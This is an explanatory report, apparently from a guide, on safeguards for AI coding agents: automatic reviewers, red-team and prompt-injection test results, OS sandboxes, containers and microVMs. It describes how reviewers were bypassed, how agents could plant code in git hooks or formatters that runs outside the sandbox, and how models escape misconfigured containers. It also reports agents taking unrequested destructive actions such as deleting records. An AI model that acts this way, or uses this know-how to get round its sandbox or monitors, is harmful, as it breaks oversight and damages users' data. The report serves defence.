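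### Real sessions and red-teaming

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, rating how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

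This is useful because the users were doing their own work. But they chose their own modes, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used a shared set of successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

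The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure may slightly understate how often the reviewer misses attacks, since Anthropic had worked on the shared ones. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates of its own, but it discusses what counts as a user's authorisation, and whether a reviewer should step in when the agent writes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it.

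Auto mode has most trouble with judging authorisation. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. *Ajar* (2026), an independent benchmark, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction to make that call came as the user's own input. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested other guardrail models on the same operations with and without authorisation. On one set of 24 pairs, the number that a model judged entirely correctly ranged from 4 to 23.

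The *Ajar* result isn't necessarily a fault, because a reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action should give a lot of weight to the user's own words. But it means auto mode offers little protection when a user asks for something harmful or pastes in instructions without reading them.

### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

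| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zero, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks in bypass mode, without any reviewer. Anthropic itself says that the results mostly measure the underlying models. The difference between Codex's two settings is larger, but Auto-review runs with a sandbox and full access doesn't, so it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

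Ten runs of one scenario also don't count as ten independent attacks. If 4% of all attacks of this kind worked reliably, a sample of 72 attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

The Codex figures are also out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) reports that a further change on 5 August made the reviewer's default settings safer for models with strong hacking abilities. Trajectory Labs also tested both products with a browser connection it had built itself, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools.

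OpenAI's own evaluation of Auto-review gave better results. The reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection attempts in the main attack categories and 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers were able to mislead it in some cases. The researchers also say that it should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

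Other researchers have bypassed these automatic reviewers. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an injection that defeated both auto mode and Auto-review in their standard configurations. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs against one of the models in the Trajectory Labs test.

These reports are consistent with the test, because it used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined attacker can keep changing an approach until something works. The zero is reasonable evidence that common injections will fail against these models, but weak evidence about an attack designed for a particular target. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because frontier models have proved so good at getting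 through firewalls when they treat the source of an instruction as trusted.

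## Operating-system sandboxes built into agent tools

The operating system applies the same limits to every command an agent runs inside a built-in sandbox, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous action, as it does with an automatic reviewer. Codex and Claude Code both include a sandbox. Codex's is on by default, but Claude Code users have to turn theirs on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file.

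### How a command runs inside the sandbox

When the agent from the failing-test example runs `npm test` in Codex, the harness starts from the session's policy, which sets where commands may read and write and whether they may use the network. In newer versions of Codex, this policy can be a permission profile, a named set of such rules. OpenAI supplies three profiles, called `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`. Users can also write their own, and OpenAI advises them to extend a built-in profile to keep its basic protections.

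The harness translates the policy into a form the operating system can enforce, then starts the shell under those limits. The test runner and any processes it starts inherit the limits, so unreviewed library code runs under the same restrictions as the test command.

If one of the tests tries to change a settings file in the home directory, the operating system blocks the change and the test gets an error. The harness returns that error to the model along with the rest of the output.

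In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested server against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. Codex's default profile gives commands no network access. Users who turn it on can have a similar proxy check each destination, and by default Codex also blocks addresses on the user's machine and private network.

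Some commands can't work within the sandbox's limits. Codex then falls back to its approval settings, so the user or the automatic reviewer may let the command exceed those limits. In Claude Code, the model reads the error and may retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which sends it through the normal permission checks. If users disable these retries, commands must stay in the sandbox unless the user has listed them as exceptions.

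Approving a retry outside the sandbox grants much more access than approving a domain. Allowing a new domain leaves the limits on files in place, but a command that runs outside the sandbox has all the user's rights, even if it only needed to write to one more directory. Anthropic therefore recommends adding that directory to the writable list instead of excluding the whole tool from the sandbox.

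### Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux

On macOS, both tools use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, so there is nothing to install. The harness writes a profile of what a process may do, and the kernel checks the process's requests against it. Willison (2025) looked into Codex's sandbox when OpenAI released the tool and found that it used `sandbox-exec`, a macOS program that runs other programs under Seatbelt. He called `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented".

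On Linux, both tools use bubblewrap, a small program that gives a process its own view of the machine. For example, most of the host's files might be read-only, the workspace writable and the network unavailable. Bubblewrap does this with namespaces, the same kernel feature that containers use. The sandbox is like a small container that lasts for one command, but the command uses the host's own files and programs instead of a separate set.

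Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel. Claude Code uses seccomp to block Unix sockets, which let programs on the same machine exchange data. Some of these sockets give access to powerful services. Anthropic warns, for example, that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the host. The seccomp filter is an optional part of Claude Code's sandbox, so users have this protection only if the filter is installed.

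Older descriptions of Codex's sandbox on Linux are out of date. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a design that used seccomp to block network access and Landlock, another kernel feature, to restrict file access. OpenAI's July 2026 documentation describes bubblewrap and seccomp as the main design, with Landlock only as a compatibility fallback.

Bubblewrap needs to create namespaces without administrator rights, which some Linux systems block. Ubuntu has blocked this by default since version 24.04. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction, while OpenAI's suggest turning it off for the whole system. Anthropic's fix seems better because it keeps the restriction in place for other programs.

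The tools also behave differently when they can't enforce the limits. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. GitLab, which wraps whole agent runs in the sandbox software that Anthropic publishes separately, has the same default and puts the warning in the job log. The default is convenient, but a user who misses the warning may wrongly believe that a sandbox is protecting them. Codex, by contrast, refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the chosen policy.

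### The sandbox OpenAI built for Windows

Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so Anthropic tells Windows users to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex and published the design, which InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reported on in June 2026.

The engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025. At that time, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. His team considered three existing Windows features and rejected all of them:

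- AppContainer isolates apps that know beforehand exactly what they need to access. An agent may need Git, Python, a package manager and whatever else the project uses, so nobody can write that list.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It isolates programs well, but it doesn't contain the user's own project and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. OpenAI could have marked the workspace as low-trust and run commands at that level, but then any other low-trust process on the machine could have written to the project too.

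The team's first prototype did not require administrator rights. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of what each identifier is allowed to do with it. OpenAI created an extra identifier that belonged to no real user and gave it write access to the workspace. Codex then ran commands with a write-restricted token, under which Windows allows a write only if the user has permission and at least one identifier on a short list does too. That list included the new identifier.

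This worked for files, but the network protection was weak. Setting up Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, so the prototype relied on environment variables that sent requests from common tools to a dead address. A malicious program could ignore the variables, and so could a harmless one that used its own networking code.

Firewall rules couldn't single out sandboxed commands while those commands ran under the user's own account. A rule for that account would have applied to everything the user did, and a rule for Python would have blocked other Python programs too. OpenAI's current design therefore creates two extra Windows accounts and runs sandboxed commands under one of them. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but don't restrict `CodexSandboxOnline`. The write-restricted token still limits where commands can write. Set-up requires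 administrator rights to create the accounts and rules.

Running commands under another account relies on the boundary between users, which Alpert considered fairly good on desktop systems. But OpenAI's set-up program deliberately lets the new account read the user's profile folder, which Windows normally prevents, because many ordinary tasks would fail without that access. Someone who creates a separate account for an agent by hand can leave their personal files inaccessible to it.

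The earlier approach, which doesn't need administrator rights, remains available as a fallback. OpenAI says the fallback has weaker network isolation and can't enforce some combinations of file rules, so Codex refuses policies that require them.

### The default limits

Codex's standard limits, set by the `:workspace` profile, are close to those that Claude Code's sandboxed Bash tool places on shell commands.

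| | Codex, `:workspace` profile | Claude Code, sandboxed Bash tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Workspace and temporary directories | Working directory |
| Protected inside the workspace | `.git` and `.codex` | Claude Code's settings files |
| Reading | Nearly everything the user can read | Nearly everything the user can read |
| Network | Off | Asks about each new domain |
| Native Windows | Yes | No |

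OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, gives a reason for each of Codex's defaults. Codex can write in the workspace by default so that it can edit source code without asking about every change.

The `.git` and `.codex` directories are exceptions because changes there could have effects outside the sandbox. Git can run scripts from `.git/hooks` automatically, so an agent that could edit them could leave code that runs the next time the user commits. The `.codex` directory contains Codex's configuration, which an agent shouldn't be able to rewrite. One drawback is that `git commit` writes to `.git`, so an agent can't commit its work without going beyond these limits.

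When the user works in a linked worktree (an extra working copy of a repository), Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the main repository's `.git` directory so that commits work, but blocks changes to its hooks and configuration. This is more convenient than making the whole directory read-only, but it leaves more of the project's history open to damage.

Commands can read many files outside the workspace because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration stored there. OpenAI says restricting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows.

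The network is off to stop commands from uploading data, including anything they read from the rest of the disk. This makes the broad read access much safer. But in a custom Codex profile, turning the network on without adding domain rules gives commands full network access, so a user who only wants to download one library could accidentally remove most of that protection.

### What the sandbox still allows

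Under these defaults, a sandboxed command can usually read the user's passwords and keys if they are stored in ordinary files. Anthropic documents this for `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, where many programmers keep the keys to their servers and Amazon cloud accounts. OpenAI gives the example of configuration files that contain API keys.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, said that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys" and that the sandbox would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection. With the defaults in the later documentation, however, a command can read those keys, and only the network limit prevents it from sending them to an attacker. The documentation more accurately describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

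A secret can also enter the conversation even when the sandbox stops commands from uploading data. If a command prints a key, the harness includes the key in the next prompt to the model. The agent could then copy the key into a source file that the user later publishes, or pass it to a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

Users of Claude Code and Codex can block reads of particular files. In Claude Code, a user can block the whole home directory but allow reads of the current project. A Codex profile can block the whole disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system files that common tools need. Codex can also block files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`, a common place for passwords. On Linux and Windows, it may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. Users can limit how deep it searches, so a low limit could leave some matching files readable.

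Blocking the directories where keys are usually stored seems worthwhile for almost everyone, since few tests or builds need those directories. Blocking the whole home directory is more likely to cause trouble, because many language tools keep their libraries and settings there.

An agent can also cause harm outside the sandbox by changing files in the workspace. OpenAI describes how an agent could put malicious code into a project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. If the user's editor runs that copy whenever they save a file, the malicious code would run outside the sandbox. The change might not show up in Git, because developers often configure Git to ignore installed packages. OpenAI uses this example to explain why it also relies on training the model to follow the user's intentions.

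Built-in sandboxes can also have bugs. According to IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*, researchers found two flaws in 2026 that let code get past Codex's limits, and OpenAI fixed them in version 0.149.0 of the command-line tool and build 26.818.21641 of the desktop app.

### What the sandbox gets in the way of

The fix for the failing test may need a library that isn't on the machine, and Codex's default profile prevents the package manager from downloading it. The user can install the library by hand, approve the agent's install command, or write a profile that allows the package registry. In Claude Code, the user can allow the registry when prompted and keep the command in the sandbox.

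Allowing the package registry is safer than running the install command outside the sandbox, because packages can run their own scripts during installation, and outside the sandbox those scripts have all the user's rights. The malicious Nx packages uploaded stolen secrets to GitHub, so a sandbox that allowed connections only to the package registry would probably have blocked the upload, though the code could still have read the secrets. It would not have blocked the upload if the user had also allowed GitHub, as many programmers would want to.

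Other tools fail for technical reasons. Anthropic says that `docker` doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, a file-watching program that the test runner Jest can use. Jest works with Watchman turned off. On a Mac, some programs written in Go may fail to verify secure connections. These include `gh` and `gcloud`, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud, and `terraform`, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure.

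Anthropic usually advises listing `docker` and these Go programs as exceptions, so that they run outside the sandbox. But they are some of the most powerful programs on a developer's machine. A mistaken `terraform` command, for example, can delete a company's servers. A permission rule that requires the user's approval before each run would restore some control.

Exceptions are also hard for a company to manage. An administrator can require the sandbox for every employee and prevent them from making more of the disk readable, but Claude Code has no equivalent lock on the list of excluded commands, so any developer can add to it.

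### The 84% figure

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal use.

A sandbox that removes most prompts could make people more careful with those that remain. In Anthropic's later study, hired testers caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. If the number of prompts causes the drop, showing fewer should help. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the remaining prompts may be harder to judge because they appear when a command needs something unusual.

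The figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, over what period, or what kind of work they were doing. It also gives no evidence for the word "safely", such as a count of harmful actions with and without the sandbox. Anthropic's employees may also have been unusually willing to adjust the settings until their tools worked.

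The comparison is also about a year old and predates auto mode, which removes most prompts. Turning on the sandbox today might therefore reduce interruptions by much less, although it would still add limits on file and network access.

A large reduction is plausible, though. About 93% of the actions in OpenAI's sample of internal Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. That figure doesn't measure a reduction in prompts, so it can't confirm the 84%, but it suggests that most of what a coding agent does fits within limits like these.

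### Why OpenAI keeps commands on the host

*Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that OpenAI chose to restrict commands in the user's existing environment, rather than move them into a container or virtual machine, because many developers customise their laptops and change the set-up whenever they like. Copying that set-up into a container can take work, and some tasks still depend on tools that run on the host.

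This is a good argument for a default. A programmer who has installed compilers, databases and small scripts over the years can start Codex, and they will mostly work. If the default were a container that lacked half of these tools, many people would probably turn it off and run the agent with full access. A moderately strong sandbox that people leave on may well prevent more damage than a stronger one they turn off.

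Running commands in the user's own environment is also the main weakness of the design, because that environment contains everything the user has accumulated, including keys and private documents, and the user has to work out what to block. A new container starts with almost none of this, so the user only has to decide what to add. Like a container, the built-in sandbox shares the host's kernel.

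*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes of a design between the two, which leave the agent on the user's Mac but send its commands to a separate Linux system. Commands there can access only the folders the user has mounted, and they can't use the network unless the user allows it. The prototypes work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

Willison's team also considered putting the agent itself inside the sandbox, but decided against it partly because the agent could then modify itself and its immediate surroundings. Codex deals with a similar problem by making its configuration directory read-only.

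The external design hides the user's keys by default, unless they are in a mounted folder. But it loses much of what OpenAI wanted to keep, because commands run on Linux. They can't build a Mac app with Apple's tools, and compiled libraries the user installed on the Mac generally won't run there. The user would have to install Linux versions, which is part of the work OpenAI was trying to avoid.

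## Containers and virtual machines that hold the whole agent

Willison's prototypes send an agent's commands to a separate Linux system but leave the agent on the user's Mac. A general isolated environment also holds the agent, including its harness.

### A container for the failing test

If the programmer wants an agent to fix the failing test while nobody is watching, one common choice is a dev container (development container). A code editor builds it from a settings file in the project. The editor's window stays on the host, but its terminal and build tools run inside the container.

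The settings file names an image, the packaged set of files the container starts from. The example in Anthropic's *Development containers* uses a plain Ubuntu Linux image and a short entry that installs Claude Code. This project would also need Node, because its test command is `npm test`. Once the editor has built the container, the programmer opens a terminal in it, starts Claude Code and signs in.

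The editor also mounts the project directory, but the agent can't see the rest of the host's disk unless someone mounts more of it. Anthropic advises against mounting `~/.ssh` or files that hold cloud credentials.

Rebuilding the container erases its home directory, including the Claude Code login. To avoid signing in again, the programmer can keep Claude Code's login, settings and session history on a volume, a storage area that remains when the container is rebuilt. Projects can share one volume, but then an agent working on one project can read the session history of the others. A separate volume for each project prevents this.

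Inside the container, the agent should run under an ordinary account, not as root, the Linux account with full administrative rights. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode, which is used for unattended work, as root on Linux or macOS.

The programmer then sets the network policy. Anthropic's example container has a firewall script that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the domains that Claude Code and the development tools need. For this job, those might be Anthropic's servers and the npm registry. Because the firewall runs inside the container, the container needs two extra network privileges. A process that became root in the container could use them to change the firewall, so a company that can filter the traffic outside the container should probably do so.

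To upload its fix, the agent also needs a GitHub credential. Lee (2026), in *Sandboxing coding agents*, describes creating a token that works for a single repository and expires after a set time. It lets the agent change code, issues and pull requests, and gives it read-only access to a few other things. Lee stores a separate token for each sandbox, because the global setting in the tool's documentation would give every sandbox access to his whole GitHub account. His agents also sign their work with a key that only they use, under the name "Micah Lee (agent)", so anyone reading the project's history can tell his changes from theirs.

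The programmer can now start the agent in bypass mode and leave it to work. Lee tested his set-up by having the agent make a small addition to a project's introductory file, which it finished in 30 seconds without asking for permission. It opened a pull request, which he reviewed and merged.

Reviewing the agent's changes through a pull request adds some safety because the user can read them on GitHub before running any of them. With a writable mount, the changes are on the host's disk as soon as the agent makes them. Docker's *Isolation layers* recommends treating the changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. That includes checking files that can run code by themselves, such as build scripts, editor tasks and the agent's own settings, before building the project or opening it in an editor. Git hooks need a separate check because `git diff`, the usual command for viewing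 changes, doesn't show them.

At the end, the programmer deletes the container and everything the agent installed in it. The mounted project and any volumes remain.

### The options, from weakest to strongest separation

The main technical difference between the options is which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

| Option | Kernel | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Dev container | Shared with the host | The user, through a code editor |
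| Custom container | Shared with the host | The user or their company |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor handles most system calls, with the host's kernel beneath it | The user, their company or a cloud service |
| MicroVM (Docker Sandboxes, podman with krun) | Its own | The user, on their own computer |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The user, their company or a cloud service |
| Claude Code cloud session | Its own | Anthropic |

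The order is approximate, because a badly configured virtual machine can be worse than a carefully configured container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation of ordinary containers as "setup dependent", and that of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if set up correctly.

On Macs and Windows computers, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so the containers share that machine's kernel, not the host's. This puts another barrier between a container and the host, but the virtual machine usually has access to many of the user's files, so it isn't equivalent to giving each agent its own virtual machine.

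**Dev containers and custom containers** use the same technology. A team can easily share a dev container because its settings file is part of the project. Claude Code doesn't require anyone to use it, though, so a programmer can still start the agent on the host unless the company blocks that with other software.

Whoever builds a custom container can choose stricter limits. Anthropic gives an example that removes all the special privileges Linux can grant to a process and prevents programs from gaining new ones. The container's system files are read-only, and its temporary directories disappear when it stops. It has no direct network access and can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so a runaway agent can't bring the host to a halt. The code is also mounted read-only, so an agent could review a project but would need a writable mount or its own copy to fix a test.

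**gVisor** sits between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, without the kernel's privileges. Malicious code would first have to defeat gVisor, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, where many customers share the company's machines. Programs that open and close many files can run much slower under gVisor.

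**MicroVMs** give each agent a separate kernel but are designed to be nearly as easy to use as containers. Docker Sandboxes, a free product, creates one for each agent. Inside it, the agent can install any software with `sudo`, which runs commands as root. Docker's *Security model* explains that the boundary around the virtual machine protects the host, so the agent doesn't need tight limits inside it.

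Podman, a container program similar to Docker, can do much the same on Linux with an add-on called krun. In 2026, Fedora Magazine published an example that runs Claude Code on a Python project, using an ordinary container image with the project mounted. The agent's account has the same ID number as the user's, so the user owns any files the agent creates. The microVM ignores the account named in the image and starts as root, so a short script has to switch accounts before the agent starts. The microVM also needs more memory than the default, or the system may kill the agent. The article warns that a microVM is "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for software that might be dangerous.

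**A full virtual machine** dedicated to the agent is the strongest form of separation, according to Anthropic. But it also says that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the software that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. Virtual machines can also make agents harder for companies to monitor. The security software that many companies install on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used by Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

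**Cloud sessions** run on the AI company's machines, so the user has almost nothing to set up. A Claude Code cloud session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and requires a Claude subscription and usually a connected GitHub account. Codex cloud sessions run in containers that OpenAI manages. The service installs the project's libraries with network access. Before the agent starts, it removes any secrets the user provided for the installation and, by default, turns off the network.

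When an agent runs in the cloud, a mistaken command can't damage the files on the user's computer, but the project has to leave that computer. A local agent also sends the model every file it reads, so this change is smaller than it seems. Companies such as Modal, E2B and Daytona rent out sandboxes that can hold various agents. Anthropic lists these companies as options for developers who build their own agents.

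### The case for one boundary around the session

The best argument for these environments is that the user draws only one boundary, and any agent can work freely within it. A container that holds Claude Code can also hold Codex, and the user doesn't have to learn how each tool's modes and rules work before trusting it. In May 2026, Docker Sandboxes supported eight agents and provided a plain shell for others.

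Agents Sandbox, a project that runs coding agents in Docker containers, describes its approach as moving the boundary "from per-command to per-session". A command that needs more access than a built-in sandbox allows triggers a new permission request. If the boundary surrounds the session, every command has the same access, so the agent can install a library, start a test database and commit its work without stopping to ask.

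Anthropic defends the same design on security grounds. In Claude Code, a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction may lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside the machine could grant it an exception.

Agents Sandbox's *Why Not Built-in Agent Sandboxes?* goes further, claiming that built-in tools force a choice between safety and usefulness and that "no combination of settings escapes this." Several of its supporting claims don't match how current tools work.

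| Claim by Agents Sandbox | Current position |
|---|---|
| Each tool has exactly two modes, restricted and unrestricted | Both have settings in between, including automatic reviewers |
| Restricted Codex can't run `git commit` | True inside the default sandbox, but the user or the reviewer can approve the command |
| Codex's network access is all or nothing | Users can allow or block individual domains |
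| A restricted agent can read the full disk | Close to the default, but users can block reads |
| With Agents Sandbox, the host is untouched | Not true of any host directory that the agent can write to |

A well-configured Codex sandbox can restrict network access more tightly than Agents Sandbox, the container meant to replace it. OpenAI's permission profiles let a user allow access to the package registry and nothing else. The advertised network policy of Agents Sandbox is "Internet yes, host blocked", which protects other services on the user's machine, but an agent in the container could still send the project's code anywhere on the internet.

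The per-session argument is weaker after these corrections but still holds. Built-in tools can now nearly match the same result, but only if the user finds and maintains the right settings for each one. A container hides the host's files by default, and a commit works without an exception.

Letting the agent act freely inside the boundary also has a drawback, because the same limits apply to every action. A container can't distinguish a routine push from a force push any better than an operating-system sandbox can. An automatic reviewer can help with this, and Anthropic suggests combining one with a container for unattended work.

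Users can also run the agent's built-in sandbox inside the container, though this can be awkward. Claude Code has to use a weaker version of its sandbox in an ordinary unprivileged container. Codex's sandbox may not start unless the container grants certain privileges, which would weaken the container's own isolation. If the sandbox can't start, OpenAI advises relying on the container and running Codex with full access inside it.

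Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host, because when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either and the whole application became unusable. The agent's code still runs in the virtual machine, and Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal. So the benefits of a fixed boundary may depend less on keeping the entire agent inside it than on whether anything outside can run the agent's commands without the limits.

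### Is an ordinary container enough?

Docker, which popularised containers, now argues that they are the wrong place to run an unsupervised agent. According to Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), containers share a kernel, which was an acceptable risk when teams wrote and reviewed their code before packaging it. An agent, however, installs packages and runs commands that nobody chose in advance.

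Docker proposes choosing the level of isolation by how much the user trusts the code. It considers a standard container enough for a team's own reviewed software, and suggests a container with fewer privileges for automated builds that use outside libraries. An agent whose steps a developer checks can run in a hardened container. Docker would use a microVM only for an unsupervised agent.

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) adds a practical reason for using microVMs. Many projects use containers, for example to start a test database, so an agent working on them needs to create containers. Doing this from inside an ordinary container usually means giving it extra privileges or access to the host's Docker service, and either can undermine the isolation. Each Docker sandbox has its own Docker service, so the agent can create containers without affecting the host's.

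Docker has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It makes the microVM product it recommends and invites companies to discuss paid deployments. One of the two people who wrote *Why MicroVMs* works in product marketing, and the post ends by claiming microVMs involve "no tradeoff". Docker's other post is more candid and mentions half an hour spent tracing a fault that appeared only in the sandbox.

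Fedora Magazine, which has no such product to sell, also concludes from recent flaws in the shared kernel that containers are not enough as a security boundary.

A separate kernel helps mainly against code written to break out, or against an agent that looks for a way out to finish its task. It adds little protection when an agent deletes the wrong directory by mistake, because that doesn't involve attacking the kernel. In the December 2025 home-directory deletion, an ordinary container would have protected the user's files as well as a microVM would have, provided the home directory wasn't mounted.

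A container also doesn't stop theft of what is already inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise using bypass mode or full access in a dev container only with trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal whatever the container holds, including the agent's own login. A microVM with the same files and open network would have the same problem.

In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models instructed to escape got out of misconfigured containers but failed the harder cases (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). Newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested, so the failures are weak evidence about what an agent could do now. The successes are more useful to someone building a container, because all of them relied on known misconfigurations or publicly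 disclosed flaws, as Help Net Security's *Breaking out* notes. Users can avoid many of these by configuring containers carefully and installing updates promptly.

### Choices that undo the isolation

Mounting too much of the host's file system as writable is probably the easiest mistake to make. If a programmer mounts the whole home directory as writable so that every tool finds its settings, a bad delete command in the container can destroy the same files as it would on the host. This is true of any type of container or virtual machine, because the user has given the agent access to those files.

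Even when only the project is mounted, the agent can leave code in Git hooks or build scripts that the host later runs. The built-in sandboxes protect some of these files by default, whereas a direct mount in Docker Sandboxes lets the agent change all of them. In this respect, moving from Codex's default sandbox to a microVM can reduce the user's protection.

Docker Sandboxes' clone mode mostly solves this. It mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy inside the microVM. The agent can commit to the copy, and its work reaches the host's repository only when the user fetches it. Users of other containers can get a similar result with an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer that the user can inspect and then apply or discard.

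Neither method hides files from the agent. In clone mode, the agent can still read every file in the repository's directory, including files Git has never tracked, such as a `.env` file full of passwords. Anthropic gives the same warning about read-only mounts in general and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

Cowork offers finer control over each folder, which can be set to read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last setting might have stopped Davidov's agent from deleting the family photos, although an agent with write access can presumably still overwrite files.

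Excess privileges are a danger mostly in ordinary containers. Docker's "privileged" setting gives a container elevated rights over the host, and people use it to let an agent run its own containers. Docker says the setting "dramatically weakens the isolation". Root access is also riskier in a container than in a virtual machine, because the container shares the host's kernel. User-namespace remapping, an optional setting, reduces this risk by making root in the container an unprivileged user on the host.

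An agent that can control the host's container service is no longer confined by its own container's settings, because the service starts containers on the host and decides what they may reach. A programmer may give the agent this access with one line of configuration, just to make a test database start. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could reliably exploit this mistake, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that it can easily arise in developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes. If a project needs containers for its tests, the user can give the agent a separate container service inside a virtual machine, as Docker Sandboxes does, or start the database in advance and let the agent connect only to that.

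## How much of a session each approach covers

A container restricts every agent that runs inside it, while an agent tool's built-in sandbox may restrict only part of that tool.

### Coverage, part by part

Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. Suppose the agent fixing the failing test gets the bug report from an MCP server, edits a source file with its file tool, which triggers a formatting hook, and then runs `npm test`. With the sandbox on, the operating system limits only the test command.

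| Part of the session | No sandbox | Permission mode | Built-in sandbox | Whole-agent container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | User's full rights | Check before the command starts, no limits afterwards | Limited, with every process they start | Limited |
| File tools | User's full rights | Check before the tool runs | Limited in Codex, not in Claude Code | Limited |
| MCP servers | User's full rights if local | Check on the agent's calls, not on what the server does | Not limited | Local servers limited, remote ones not |
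| Hooks | User's full rights | No check, because the harness runs them itself | Not limited in Claude Code | Limited |
| Second agent from another vendor | User's full rights | Check on the command that starts it, then its own settings | Limited only if it starts as a sandboxed command | Limited if it runs in the same container |

Codex's sandbox covers more of a session than Claude Code's. OpenAI says the sandbox applies to Codex's built-in file operations and to the commands Codex starts, but not to MCP servers.

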